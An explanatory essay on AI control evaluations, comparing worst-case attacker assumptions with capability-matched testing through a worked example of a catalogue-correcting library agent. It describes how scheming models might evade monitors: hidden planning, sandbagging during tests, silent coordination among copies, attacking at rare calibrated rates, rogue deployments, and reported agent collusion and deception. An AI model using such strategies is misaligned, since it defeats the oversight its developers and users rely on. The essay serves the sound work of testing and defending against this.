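# Worst-case assumptions and judgment in AI control evaluations

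## What a control evaluation measures and where judgment enters

AI control is the branch of AI safety research on limiting the harm an AI system can do when its aims differ from its developer's. Its central test is the control evaluation, which assesses whether safeguards would hold if the system were trying to defeat them. The systems are mostly AI agents, programs that use large language models to carry out long tasks, such as writing and running software, with little supervision. The safeguards include monitoring, limits on access and human approval for important actions. Evaluators use the results to estimate how likely serious harm would be if the system tried to cause it.

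Researchers call the behaviour that evaluators assume in such a test *scheming*. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) defines it as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, meaning goals the developer did not intend. A model that gives bad advice by mistake is not scheming, and neither is one that openly refuses an instruction. Some earlier writers used the word only for a strategy that a model might follow during training. Balesni and colleagues extend it to models already in use. The broader sense matters here because the safeguards have to work however the model acquired its goals.

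### Why suppose that one's own model is scheming

A developer can run a control evaluation without believing that its model is a schemer. A bank that requires two signatures on a large transfer does not accuse its clerks of theft; it would just rather not rely on their honesty alone. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, reason in much this way when they set out Google DeepMind's approach. They would first try to train a model with the intended aims. They would then add a second line of defence in case the training failed, and for that purpose treat the AI system as an untrusted insider, an idea they take from computer security. The training may well fail. Developers "cannot yet guarantee that these systems will always behave as intended", according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). (AISI is the UK government's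 AI Security Institute.)

Researchers also try to find out whether a model is in fact scheming. *SchemeArena* (2026), for example, is a stress test for scheming in AI agents. One method is to stage a situation in which a scheming model would have a strong reason to reveal its aims. If the model reveals them, the developer has learnt something important, but if it does not, the result is hard to interpret. Balesni and colleagues point out that a scheming model might suspect a test, or might think the opportunity real but not worth the risk of discovery. It might also act on its aims too rarely for a test of ordinary length to detect. If it acted on one opportunity in 10,000, their illustrative rate, a test with 1,000 opportunities would catch it less than one time in ten.

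METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, faced a version of this difficulty when it reviewed a 2025 Anthropic risk report on the model Claude Opus 4. METR thought the model could in theory be doing a lot of misaligned reasoning that the report's evaluations would not have made obvious. It still considered this unlikely, partly from experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited, so only some of the reassurance came from how the model had behaved.

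Developers can test a model's abilities directly. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* tests whether a model can work out facts about its own deployment and reason its way around oversight. DeepMind argues that a model that fails these tests very likely could not scheme successfully, and a developer who accepts that argument has little need for a control evaluation. Developers need one when a model might be able to scheme and nobody can vouch for its aims. Evaluators then assume the model has bad aims and ask only what would happen as a result.

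### Risk given scheming

What they are looking for is the probability of an unacceptable outcome given scheming, or *risk given scheming* for short. Overall risk is this figure multiplied by the probability that the model is scheming in the first place. With invented values of 10% for scheming and 3% for risk given scheming:

0.10 × 0.03 = 0.003, an overall risk of 0.3%.

Balesni and colleagues split the 10% into the probability that the model can scheme and the probability that it will if it can. They regard the science of alignment as too young for a developer to rest its main argument on the claim that a model able to scheme won't. A control evaluation provides evidence only about the 3%. A developer that can't defend an estimate of the probability of scheming can set it to 1, which makes the overall risk 3%.

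The multiplication organises the reasoning, and I don't mean to imply more precision than its users claim. Balesni and colleagues say that a safety argument need not end in a number, and that numbers from current methods would very likely be miscalibrated. Anthropic states its overall estimate in words. It raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

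The estimate, whether numerical or verbal, becomes evidence in a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AI developers took the idea from safety-critical industries, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) recounts its history there. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues) works through a hypothetical example in which a company wants to show that an agent it uses internally will not leak sensitive information. The argument rests on the claims that the red team drew out the model's full ability to do this harm, that the safeguards work at least as well in deployment as in the test, and that the developer was cautious in extrapolating from the test to deployment. If any of these claims is false, a good test result does not show that the deployment is safe.

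### The red team, the blue team and the judge

AISI's *How to evaluate control measures for AI agents?* describes a control evaluation as a game between two teams. The *blue team* designs the safeguards. The *red team*, made up of people with their tools and models, plays the scheming AI system and tries to cause harm despite the safeguards. Balesni and colleagues add a judge and propose a procedure for all three.

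The blue team first describes its safeguards and explains why they should be enough. The red team replies with a failure it thinks is still possible, a test that would reveal it, and a plan of attack. The judge then decides whether the failure would be serious enough to invalidate the safety case, whether the test is a good way to detect it, and whether the attack is fair. If the answer to any of these is no, the red team makes a new proposal. Otherwise it runs the test. If the safeguards fail, the blue team repairs them and another round starts. If not, the red team moves on to its next proposal. The process ends when the red team has no more proposals that the judge will accept, though the red team can reopen it after deployment. Balesni and colleagues say that nobody has tried this procedure extensively.

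The result depends heavily on which attacks the judge counts as fair. An attack that uses knowledge or skill far beyond the real model's may make the danger look greater than it is. But if the judge disallows too much, the red team's failure is poor evidence that the real model would also fail. Balesni and colleagues therefore require a red team that is better than the model at subverting the safeguards. To decide what to allow, the judge has to assess *attacker realism*, meaning how closely the red team's knowledge, planning and skill match the real model's, even though nobody has knowingly observed a scheming model in the deployment at issue.

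### Judgment calls and mechanical procedures

A step in an evaluation is a *mechanical procedure* if two competent teams, given the same evidence and the same written rules, would reach the same answer, and a *judgment call* if they could reasonably differ. A judgment call can become mechanical when somebody writes a better rule. For example, "Count the runs in which the agent deleted a file" is mechanical, but "Use a realistically skilled attacker" requires judgment, at least until someone specifies how skilled that is.

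Part of the work is already mechanical. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that the line between what a red-team test can and cannot support is "calculable rather than merely a matter of judgment". Her formula gives the largest factor by which a single result can change one's belief under a fixed testing budget. When she applied it to eight existing test suites, she found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Even 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 0.3%. Two teams with the same inputs will get the same result, but those inputs include how often the testing procedure would bring out harm if the system were dangerous and how often if it were not. In a control evaluation, that means estimating how often the red team would succeed against safeguards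 that the real model could defeat, so evaluators must judge how realistic the red team is before they can use the formula.

Competent teams do make different judgments in practice. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers examined DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm through scheming. DeepMind had not defined severe harm in its safety case, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also disputed DeepMind's premise that a misaligned AI would need the stealth of a top human to do such damage, citing accidents as counterexamples. In the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, one faulty update cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Faulty trading software lost Knight Capital more than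 $460 million within 45 minutes in 2012.

The Knight Capital loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, so whether it counts against DeepMind's premise depends on where one sets the threshold, and one cannot work that out from the facts of the incident. DeepMind's safety case was an argument about ability, not a control evaluation, but a judge in a control evaluation has to make the same choice when deciding which outcomes are unacceptable.

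### One evaluation, from question to number

Suppose a national library wants an AI agent to correct errors in its catalogue, such as misspelt names and duplicate entries. It plans to run forty copies of the agent for a month. Software will screen every change, and librarians will look at some. The library wants to know whether these safeguards would hold against a scheming agent. The judge decides that the outcome is unacceptable if the entry for a unique manuscript disappears and nobody notices by the end of the month. The teams build a copy of the catalogue, fill it with invented manuscripts, and satisfy the judge that it is close enough to the real one. They will simulate the month many times, with the red team directing the agent. The written rules tell the red team to play "a realistic scheming agent", without further detail.

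The evaluators must now decide what the attacker knows. The real agent may have learnt from the staff manual which changes librarians look at, it may have worked this out from the corrections it receives, or it may not know. Team A lets its red team read the manual. This access is an *affordance*, meaning something the rules allow the red team to know, use or do. Team B is just as careful, but withholds the manual because it is not among the files the agent can open.

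The attacker also needs a plan, so someone must decide how well it can plan. Three people who spend three weeks testing ideas against the simulated safeguards will probably come up with a better plan than an agent that has to devise one mid-task without rehearsal, but nobody knows how much better. Asking the agent for its best plan does not help much, since a scheming agent would have every reason to withhold it. Team A uses the human plan, and Team B uses one that the agent produced.

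Another question is whether the forty copies also coordinate. Copies of one model might independently arrive at the same plan and each carry out a small part of it, or they might get in each other's way. Team A's red team scripts the cooperation in advance, which may give the attacker an ability that the real copies lack. Team B has each copy act alone.

Finally, the teams must judge how well the attacker can carry out the plan. Both have the agent itself perform the steps after *elicitation*, prompting or training a model so that a test shows what it is able to do. If the agent makes clumsy mistakes, it may really be clumsy, or the red team may have prompted it badly. The agent may also actually be scheming, and performing badly on purpose to make the safeguards look stronger than they are. Team A has a person correct the mistakes, while Team B accepts them as a true measure of the agent's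 skill.

The rest of the work is mostly counting. Each team simulates 1,000 months for each of its plans and reports the result for the most successful one, because it assumes a scheming agent would choose that plan. Team A records 30 successes, so it estimates a 3% risk if the agent is scheming, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 4%. Team B records 5, which gives 0.5%, with an interval of roughly 0.2% to 1.2%. Neither team has miscounted, and more runs would not make their estimates agree. If both put the probability of scheming at 10%, Team A reports an overall risk of 0.3% and Team B reports 0.05%. A library willing to accept a risk of 0.1% should therefore go ahead if it relies on Team B's estimate, but not if it relies on Team A's.

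There are three main positions on what evaluators should do about this. The first is that the rules should resolve each such doubt in the attacker's favour, as Team A did, so that nobody has to judge how realistic the attacker is. The second, which AISI defends, is that developers should use what they know of a model's limitations to decide how strong an attacker its safeguards must withstand. The third is that worst-case rules only move the judgment into choosing the assumptions and deciding whether a test has satisfied them.

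## The case for assuming the worst about the attacker

In the library example, Team A gave its attacker knowledge, planning and cooperation that the team could not show the real agent would have. Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI control at Redwood Research, defends such generous assumptions in *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*. He calls an assumption *conservative* if being wrong about it would mean that the true risk is lower than the estimate.

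Shlegeris doubts that most of the risk from misaligned AI comes from situations where all his assumptions hold, and thinks the first models able to cause a catastrophe may well be less competent than he assumes. He makes the assumptions anyway because each is plausible, because safeguards that work when the assumptions are true also work when they are false, and because they make a test much simpler to run and judge.

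### Seven assumptions about the attacker

Shlegeris lists seven things that his work on control often takes for granted:

- The model consistently tries to defeat the safeguards.
- It is very good at planning how to do this, and can plan without leaving anything that people could read.
- All copies of the model follow one coordinated strategy.
- The model knows exactly which safeguards the developer uses.
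- It knows a lot about the range of tasks it will receive.
- Its copies are perfect at settling on the same signal without discussing it.
- It can act at random with a precisely chosen frequency, for example on one task in 10,000.

The signal is what game theorists call a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling. Two people who have to meet in a strange city but cannot phone each other may both go to the main railway station, because each expects the other to think of it. Copies of a model that could not exchange messages would need a similar signal that the developer did not notice. They would also need to misbehave at the right rate, since a model that misbehaves at every opportunity is easy to catch and one that never does achieves nothing. If the best rate is very low, each copy has to hit it without help. A copy that aims to act on one task in 10,000 but acts on one in 100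 may expose all the others.

His case is strongest for the assumptions about what the model knows. A model's training data may include news reports and published papers about the company that runs it. The company may also train the model on internal facts, much as employees of a technology firm learn how its systems work, because withholding those facts would make the model less useful. The model could notice some safeguards as it worked and guess others by considering what a sensible developer would do.

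Shlegeris argues that planning an attack is easier than it looks. He thinks someone with an IQ of 140 who knows mathematics and game theory could often find a near-optimal strategy in under an hour, at least against the safeguards he expects developers to use. A dangerous model would have to do about that much reasoning in a form nobody could read. Models already do some reasoning without writing it out, and future designs may do more. He considers it fairly implausible that a model would hide a plan inside ordinary written reasoning. The one-hour figure is his impression, not an experimental result, but the argument holds as long as such planning is possible.

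He is least sure about the signals. He thinks a vastly superhuman system could probably agree on one, but he does not know whether a model about as clever as a top human expert could. The task does not look very hard, yet nothing in ordinary training obviously teaches it.

Another of his arguments applies to several of the assumptions. Training against scheming is likely to remove incompetent schemers more often than competent ones. In an invented example, 80 of every 100 possible schemers are clumsy and 20 are competent, and training eliminates 90% of the clumsy ones but only 30% of the competent ones. That leaves 8 clumsy schemers and 14 competent ones, which raises the competent share from 20% to 64%. Schemers become rarer, but a model that still schemes after the training is, on average, closer to the worst case than a schemer picked at random beforehand.

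Shlegeris can imagine scheming models arriving in three stages. The earliest would have important weaknesses, later ones would have all the abilities on his list, and the last would be far more powerful than that. He thinks worst-case assumptions suit the middle stage. He wants research on the earliest models that does not make these assumptions, and he would devote about half of all AI control work to research that does.

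### Why a bound on the best strategy covers the others

The assumptions about planning and knowledge let evaluators stop asking which strategy the model would choose. Let *S* be the set of strategies open to the model, and let *r(s)* be the probability that strategy *s* ends in an unacceptable outcome, given the safeguards and the model's skill in carrying it out. The model will follow some strategy *s₀* that the evaluators do not know. Whatever it is,

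r(s₀) ≤ the largest value of r(s) for any s in S.

If the evaluators can show that the right-hand side is at most 8%, the left-hand side is at most 8% too. They do not have to know how well the model plans, what its ultimate goals are or whether its copies cooperate. A model that picks among several strategies at random does no better, because an average cannot be higher than the largest number in it. Extra knowledge does not weaken the argument either. As long as the safeguards stay fixed, an attacker that learns more about them can ignore what it has learnt and use any strategy it had before.

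A worst-case figure is only an upper bound on the true risk. A figure of 8% is compatible with a true risk of 1%, because the assumed attacker may be much stronger than the real model. A low figure is reassuring, but only if the red team found a strategy at least as good as the one the model would find. If the red team's best plan succeeds 3% of the time and it missed a plan that would succeed 8% of the time, the true risk could be above 3%.

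It can be very unrealistic to assume that a model would use the best available attack strategy. In an example Shlegeris gives, *Adaptive Deployment of Untrusted LLMs Reduces Distributed Threats* needed a complicated numerical optimisation, run on graphics processors, to work out how often a scheming model should attack. Shlegeris calls it basically absurd to think that an AI could solve the same problem in its head, and admits that it felt a bit silly to spend time and money on the solution.

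He keeps the assumption because evaluators have to assume something about the attacker's strategy, and he knows of no alternative as principled or as hard to distort by accident. Suppose a team credited the model with 60% of the optimal attacker's success. It would need a reason to choose 60% over 50% or 80%, and an employer impatient to deploy could push it toward 50%. Assuming the best strategy gives different teams the same target, though they may still fail to find it.

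### Where the worst case stops

Shlegeris assumes the worst about some things, but not that the model carries out its plans perfectly, because then there would be little point in testing. Almost any useful agent could cause a disaster through some sequence of actions, and a perfect attacker would find it. In the original AI control paper, as Shlegeris recounts, the red team's model sometimes wrote harmful code that got past every safeguard. The researchers measured how often this happened and used the frequency as a conservative estimate of risk, rather than concluding that the safeguards were worthless.

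The rules therefore let the red team prepare for as long as it likes. It may study the kind of tasks the model will receive, practise against safeguards, calculate how often to attack, and train the model to follow the resulting plan. But it may not see the particular inputs used in the test. During the test, the model has to adapt the plan to those inputs and produce the harmful action itself.

In the library example, Shlegeris's rules would let the red team read the manual and rehearse on a practice catalogue for three weeks. The team would not know which entries the agent would meet in the test month, and it could not intervene in the agent's work once the month began. Team A broke the rule against intervening when it had a person correct the agent's mistakes, so its attacker was stronger than the rules allow. Team B's attacker was weaker than the rules call for, because Team B accepted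 the agent's clumsiness instead of first training the agent to do the damage as well as it could.

Shlegeris suggests calling such tests "black-box plan-conservative control evaluations". The name is accurate, since the evaluators are conservative about the plan and try to measure everything after it. "Black-box" means that they judge the model by what it does, not by looking inside it. He regrets having used the word "control" both for these tests and for the wider aim of reducing the risk if the model is scheming. Evaluators can pursue the wider aim with less conservative tests, as AISI proposes.

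He accepts that drawing the line at planning is a choice. Many people worried about AI would prefer the more cautious policy of not building or deploying any very capable model that might plausibly be dangerously misaligned. He thinks control is more achievable in the political conditions he expects, and points out that nobody has clearly defined "very capable".

The line is a little blurred, because a red team could write a plan so detailed that the model had almost nothing left to work out. Hiding the test inputs limits this, but only if they differ enough from the practice ones. If every manuscript in the test catalogue closely resembled one from the rehearsal, the agent could repeat a memorised trick, and the evaluators would learn little about how it would cope with an unfamiliar manuscript.

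### What the rule saves the evaluators from estimating

Suppose a test of this kind finds that an agent's attempts at harm succeed 8% of the time if it both knows the safeguards and plans optimally. If either condition fails, they succeed 1% of the time. Write *k* for the probability that the real agent knows the safeguards and *p* for the probability that it plans optimally, and treat the two as independent. The risk given scheming is then

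8% × kp + 1% × (1 − kp) = 1% + 7% × kp.

Evaluators who give each of the two conditions a 10% probability get 1% + 7% × 0.01 = 1.07%. Those who give each 50% get 1% + 7% × 0.25 = 2.75%, and those who give each 90% get 1% + 7% × 0.81 = 6.67%. The highest estimate is more than six times the lowest, even though all the evaluators accept the same test results and formula.

Evaluators who follow the worst-case rule report 8% and need neither *k* nor *p*. They also don't need to know whether the two conditions are independent. They may well not be, since an agent clever enough to work out the safeguards is probably clever enough to plan well. If each condition has a 50% chance of holding, the chance that both hold could be anywhere from 0% to 50%, depending on how the conditions are correlated, and the estimate would range from 1% to 4.5%.

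The worst-case rule also reduces the testing needed, because evaluators don't have to measure the 1%. That saves only one experiment in this example, but Shlegeris lists more assumptions. If we grant that the model is trying to defeat the safeguards, six remain. If each is either true or false, there are 64 combinations, and a full estimate could need a success rate and a probability for each.

The usefulness of the 8% worst-case figure depends on how much risk the developer will accept. If the limit is 10%, the agent passes whatever the values of *k* and *p*. If the limit is 0.5%, the agent fails on every estimate. The hard case is a limit between 1% and 8%, where the rule requires the developer to reject the agent even though a team that knew it well might reasonably approve it. The developer can then strengthen the safeguards until the worst-case figure falls below the limit, or argue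 that the agent is weaker than the rule assumes, which would require defending values for *k* and *p* after all.

### Planning is harder to measure than execution

Shlegeris doubts that better research would supply those values. His method for measuring a skill that a model may be hiding is to train the model on tasks that need the skill, using demonstrations and rewards, and see how well it performs. The result may be too low if the model manages to hold back, or too high if the training teaches it something it could not do before. To guard against a result that is too high, evaluators need many varied tasks, and they must keep the training tasks well apart from the test tasks.

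This method works fairly well for execution, because an evaluator can ask a model to introduce an unnoticed error into any of thousands of catalogue entries and check each attempt. It works badly for planning, because defeating a set of safeguards may take only a few good ideas, and once training has taught the model those ideas, evaluators have no new ones left to test it on. With the coordination signals, training might drastically improve an ability that the model barely had. A neural network can learn to act once in 10,000 times so easily that the training would probably succeed, and evaluators still wouldn't know whether the model could have done it without the training.

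Researchers have tried to measure planning directly. Shlegeris usually assumes the worst, but he cites *Subversion Strategy Eval*, which tested how well AI systems strategize against safeguards, as an exception. He doubts whether such tests will support strong conclusions in future. He suggests partial remedies, such as testing less important strategic skills, testing other skills of similar difficulty, and plotting how performance changes with scale. But without substantial advances, he expects evaluators to be reduced to guessing from a model's general performance.

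This seems to me his best argument. A guess about a model's planning could be wrong in either direction, and the evaluators would not know which. If they assume the model plans optimally, they know that any error on that point makes it look more dangerous than it is. This reasoning does not apply to execution, where they still have to rule out the possibility that the model is hiding its skill during the test.

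### Less room to choose favourable evidence

A developer that is allowed to argue that its model lacks one of the abilities has an incentive to find evidence for that claim. Shlegeris worries about deliberately misleading arguments, and also about honest researchers who run several weak experiments and come to rely on the ones that happened to look reassuring.

Even honest researchers can easily get a falsely reassuring result by chance. Suppose a model has all six abilities, and a developer runs two experiments on each. If every experiment has a 5% chance of wrongly suggesting the ability is missing, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false reassurance is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. In the example above, one false finding that the agent could not plan would be enough to cut the reported risk from 8% to 1%. Under the worst-case rule, the developer could publish that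 finding but could not use it to lower the estimate.

Assuming the worst about the attacker does not stop a developer from hiring a weak red team, but it does give a sceptical reviewer less to examine. The reviewer has to decide whether anyone could have found a better plan than the red team's, and whether the model carried out that plan as well as it could. Without the assumption, the reviewer would also have to assess a dozen experiments on what the model cannot do, and any that the developer left out.

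### A test that a regulator could require

If evidence of this kind is easier for an outsider to check, a government might be able to demand it. Shlegeris imagines regulators who want developers to show that they are not imposing a substantial risk of an AI takeover. These regulators would benefit from being able to name a procedure that is enough to establish safety, is not too burdensome, and rules out arguments based on evidence that nobody outside the company can interpret. Letting the red team plan freely, training the model to follow the plan, and counting the successes on new inputs is much closer to such a procedure than showing that the model is a poor strategist. Cryptographers similarly design systems on the assumption that the enemy knows how they work.

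This was a large part of Shlegeris's original enthusiasm for AI control, and he later lost some of it. He had become more pessimistic about strong regulation, and all the AI companies considered his level of conservatism too burdensome. He had also found the procedure messier than he had hoped. He still thought it would be reasonable to impose all his assumptions if there were the political will to make companies demonstrate a takeover risk below 1%. But he thought it more than 50% likely that, if AI surpassing human abilities arrived within five years, no leading company would be following plans backed by clear evidence that they would keep catastrophic risk below 1% a year.

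Part of this pessimism looks overdone by late 2026. He had written that companies were not very likely to make safety cases that others could follow. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and accepted that its new requirements would slow releases.

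However, OpenAI wrote these requirements for itself, and they are not the test Shlegeris had in mind. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, points out that the September guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment inside or outside the company. According to the Chinese journalist 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone outside the training team must write a report looking for holes in the safety case, and each senior leader who reviews it can veto the run. Auditors are to have enough access to check the case. These are serious precautions, but the veto depends on the judgment of the person who holds it. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi lists worst-case stress tests as one item in a long outline of the guidelines, and doubts that carrying out the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced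 system.

OpenAI has also shown that it will make some sacrifices for safety. According to thezvi, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and too willing to act without permission. But OpenAI was responding to misbehaviour it had observed. A worst-case control evaluation could require a company to hold back a model that had behaved perfectly, which is much harder to explain to investors.

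Illinois provides better evidence against Shlegeris's pessimism because its rules are compulsory. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The bill passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Its main duties fall on developers of the most advanced models with annual revenues above $500 million (Cooley, 2026). They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. From 2028 they must also pay for an annual independent audit, the first such requirement in the United States according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

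The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer substantially complied with the Act's framework requirements, not on whether the safeguards would stop a scheming model. A developer that promised an easy test and then ran it might receive a clean report. But if a developer wrote a plan-conservative control evaluation into its framework, the auditor would have a clear rule to check, which is easier than checking a vague one. Shlegeris's argument could therefore regain some of its force even if no regulator ever named his procedure.

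President Trump and executives from six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord is voluntary and does not set a single testing method, though the signatories are to meet regularly to agree on standards. A company could therefore meet all of its terms without running a control evaluation. Trump called the approach corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

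Shlegeris's point about cost has held up better. On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing OpenAI's own training in September as a reason for common standards. Their proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments might play, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company that takes precautions alone risks falling behind its rivals, but that risk is much smaller if they have to meet the same standards.

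Shlegeris was thus too pessimistic about whether legislators would require outside checks at all, but neither the Illinois audits nor the accord holds companies to the standard he proposed. His other arguments do not depend on politics. A developer that tests a model only for its own information still has no good way to measure *k* and *p*, and can still be misled by a lucky result.

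## The case for matching the test to the model's measured abilities

A developer that cannot quantify how well its model plans still knows a lot about the model. It may have seen the model lose track of a long task, or repeat a mistake that a person would have noticed. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni, Buck Shlegeris and Geoffrey Irving argued in 2025 that evaluators should use such knowledge. Their proposal, which AISI summarises, matches the red team's affordances to the model's *capability profile*, a record of the abilities and limits that would matter if the model were trying to defeat the safeguards.

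Shlegeris therefore co-wrote the main alternative to his own rules. The two positions are consistent, since he never thought that worst-case assumptions suited the earliest and weakest schemers. But under the proposal, evaluators must establish that a model lacks an ability, which he finds very difficult.

### Control levels

The proposal sorts models into *AI control levels* (ACLs), from ACL-0, for models that cannot scheme competently, to ACL-5, for models whose scheming abilities vastly exceed those of humans. The level determines what the red team may do. At ACL-4, for example, a model can reason without writing its reasoning down, so evaluators cannot count on reading its plans. The rules therefore let the red team work out an attack beforehand and train the model to carry it out, much as in Shlegeris's plan-conservative test. Evaluators have less reason to supply a plan if the model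 still has to write its plans out.

The choice between the two approaches matters mainly for models below ACL-5. AISI argues that existing control methods are not enough for ACL-5 systems, and that controlling them would take fundamental research breakthroughs.

In the library example, the evaluators might first test whether the agent can work out, from a month of corrections, which changes the librarians look at. The red team would be allowed to read the staff manual if the agent found the pattern in 150 of 200 trials, but not if it found it in none. Team B withheld the manual only because the agent could not open the file, but the agent might have been able to learn the same facts another way. Under the capability-matched approach, Team B would have needed evidence for each weakness it gave its attacker.

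A profile of a model's abilities goes out of date. Even if the model stays the same, its *scaffolding*, the software that gives it tools and organises its work, may improve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approval of an agent as something developers must keep reassessing while the agent operates. However, AISI expects most releases to be only slightly more capable than the ones before, so a developer can reuse much of the old safety case and concentrate on what has changed. That expectation is an assumption about the model, and a sudden jump in some ability would make the old evidence misleading.

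### Why a real model would probably fall short of the best attack

AISI thinks near-term models are unlikely to be able to respond optimally to the safeguards around them. A model in deployment cannot rehearse as a human red team can, and its first failed attempt may expose it. Shlegeris's example of the optimisation on graphics processors supports the same conclusion.

AISI made this argument in 2025, and some of the models it considered near-term have since arrived. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed whether the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but not the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring.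 A capability profile should support this kind of judgement, that agents have one ability but lack another.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had worked together although the company meant to isolate them. Evaluators therefore have less reason than before to assume that copies of a model will act alone. But these agents relied on written messages and did not always coordinate well, so the case for assuming that copies can coordinate perfectly and silently remains unproven.

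### What the stricter test costs

If the assumed attacker is much stronger than the real model, the developer adds protection that it does not need. Suppose the library's forty agents make 50,000 changes a month. To keep the risk from a worst-case attacker below the library's limit, librarians must review 20% of the changes. Against an attacker matched to the agents' measured abilities, 2% would be enough. At two minutes per change, the stricter rule takes about 333 hours of librarians' time a month and the matched rule about 33. If the agents save the library 250 hours of work a month, review under the stricter rule takes more time than the agents save.

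Unlike a library, which can do without the agents, an AI company under commercial pressure is more likely to drop the safeguards. AISI points out that AI developers already use simple forms of control, such as human approval and red teaming, and suggests that developers think of control as scaling up these practices. A company that would refuse to start with the strongest test may accept a somewhat stronger one with each new model.

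If the agents are more capable than their profile suggests, the library is saving 300 hours a month by taking a risk it does not know about.

### When the worst case ranks safeguards badly

Assuming a stronger attacker can distort a developer's choice of safeguards, because some safeguards lose much more of their effectiveness than others as the attacker becomes stronger. A high estimate of risk might do little harm if it were equally high for every safeguard, since the developer would still pick the best one. Shlegeris concedes that a developer who allocates all its effort by worst-case results will undervalue safeguards that depend on the attacker having a weakness. For instance, using one copy of an untrusted model to check another's work is easy and probably works very well if the copies cannot or will not collude.

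Suppose two safeguards cost the same. Safeguard A lets through 5% of attempts at harm in the worst case and 4% in the likely case, where the attacker has the weaknesses shown in the model's profile. Safeguard B lets through 9% in the worst case and 0.5% in the likely case. An evaluator who follows the worst-case rule chooses A for its lower worst-case rate, even though B lets through one-eighth as many attempts in the case the evaluator expects.

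Let *q* be the probability that the worst case holds. The average share of attempts that succeed is then

A: 4% + 1% × q

B: 0.5% + 8.5% × q

| Probability of the worst case | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.1% | 1.35% |
| 30% | 4.3% | 3.05% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 4.75% |
| 70% | 4.7% | 6.45% |

B is better whenever *q* is below about 47%, so the evaluator can choose between the safeguards without knowing *q* exactly. If the evidence puts *q* between 5% and 35%, B is the better choice, even though the estimate for B could be anywhere from about 0.9% to 3.5%, which is too wide a range for a safety case with a limit of 2%. Evaluators can therefore use a rough capability profile to decide which safeguards to build well before they can trust it to show that a deployment is safe.

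A defender of the worst-case rule can answer that the developer may have to promise a regulator that no more than 6% of attempts would succeed, whatever the model's abilities. The developer could keep that promise with A but not with B. This is a good reason to prefer A in a safety case, but not a good reason to stop developing B. Shlegeris recommends spending most of the effort under conservative assumptions and then giving extra weight, case by case, to safeguards that such tests undervalue. He gives no rule for how much extra weight, so two competent teams could follow his advice and fund different safeguards.

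### Measuring a skill without teaching it

The worst-case approach can also exaggerate how well a model would carry out a plan, because training the model for the test may teach it a skill it lacked. Researchers call this *over-elicitation*. *Red vs Blue, but for Evals*, a post that treats evaluations as a contest between the model and its testers, sets the right level of elicitation at what the model could achieve by *self-elicitation*. In self-elicitation, the model hides an ability during the test, then uses it in deployment as well as it can without the evaluators' help.

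Suppose the library's agent, on its own, could remove an entry unnoticed in 5% of attempts. The red team shows it 2,000 demonstrations, after which it succeeds in 40%. The evaluators then overstate the agent's own success rate by a factor of eight, and they can't easily discover the error because they observe only the 40%. Nobody has a good method for measuring self-elicitation, and the post predicts that future models will be much better at it than current ones.

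The problem is worst for skills that are easy to teach, such as acting on one task in 10,000, or behaving well during testing and then changing at some sign that testing is over. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* considers training a model directly in the second skill, with the year 2024 in the prompt as the sign. Even GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, could probably learn to do this, so success would prove little.

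Researchers disagree about how often training creates abilities and how often it uncovers existing ones. *Red vs Blue, but for Evals* suggests that it rarely creates them. A model's original training is many orders of magnitude larger than any later fine-tuning. When Anthropic compared the original version of one of its models with a version trained to be helpful, only about 1% of the internal features it identified were new. Developers may also train a dangerous skill into the deployed model, deliberately or through carelessness, in which case the trained model's result is the right one to use.

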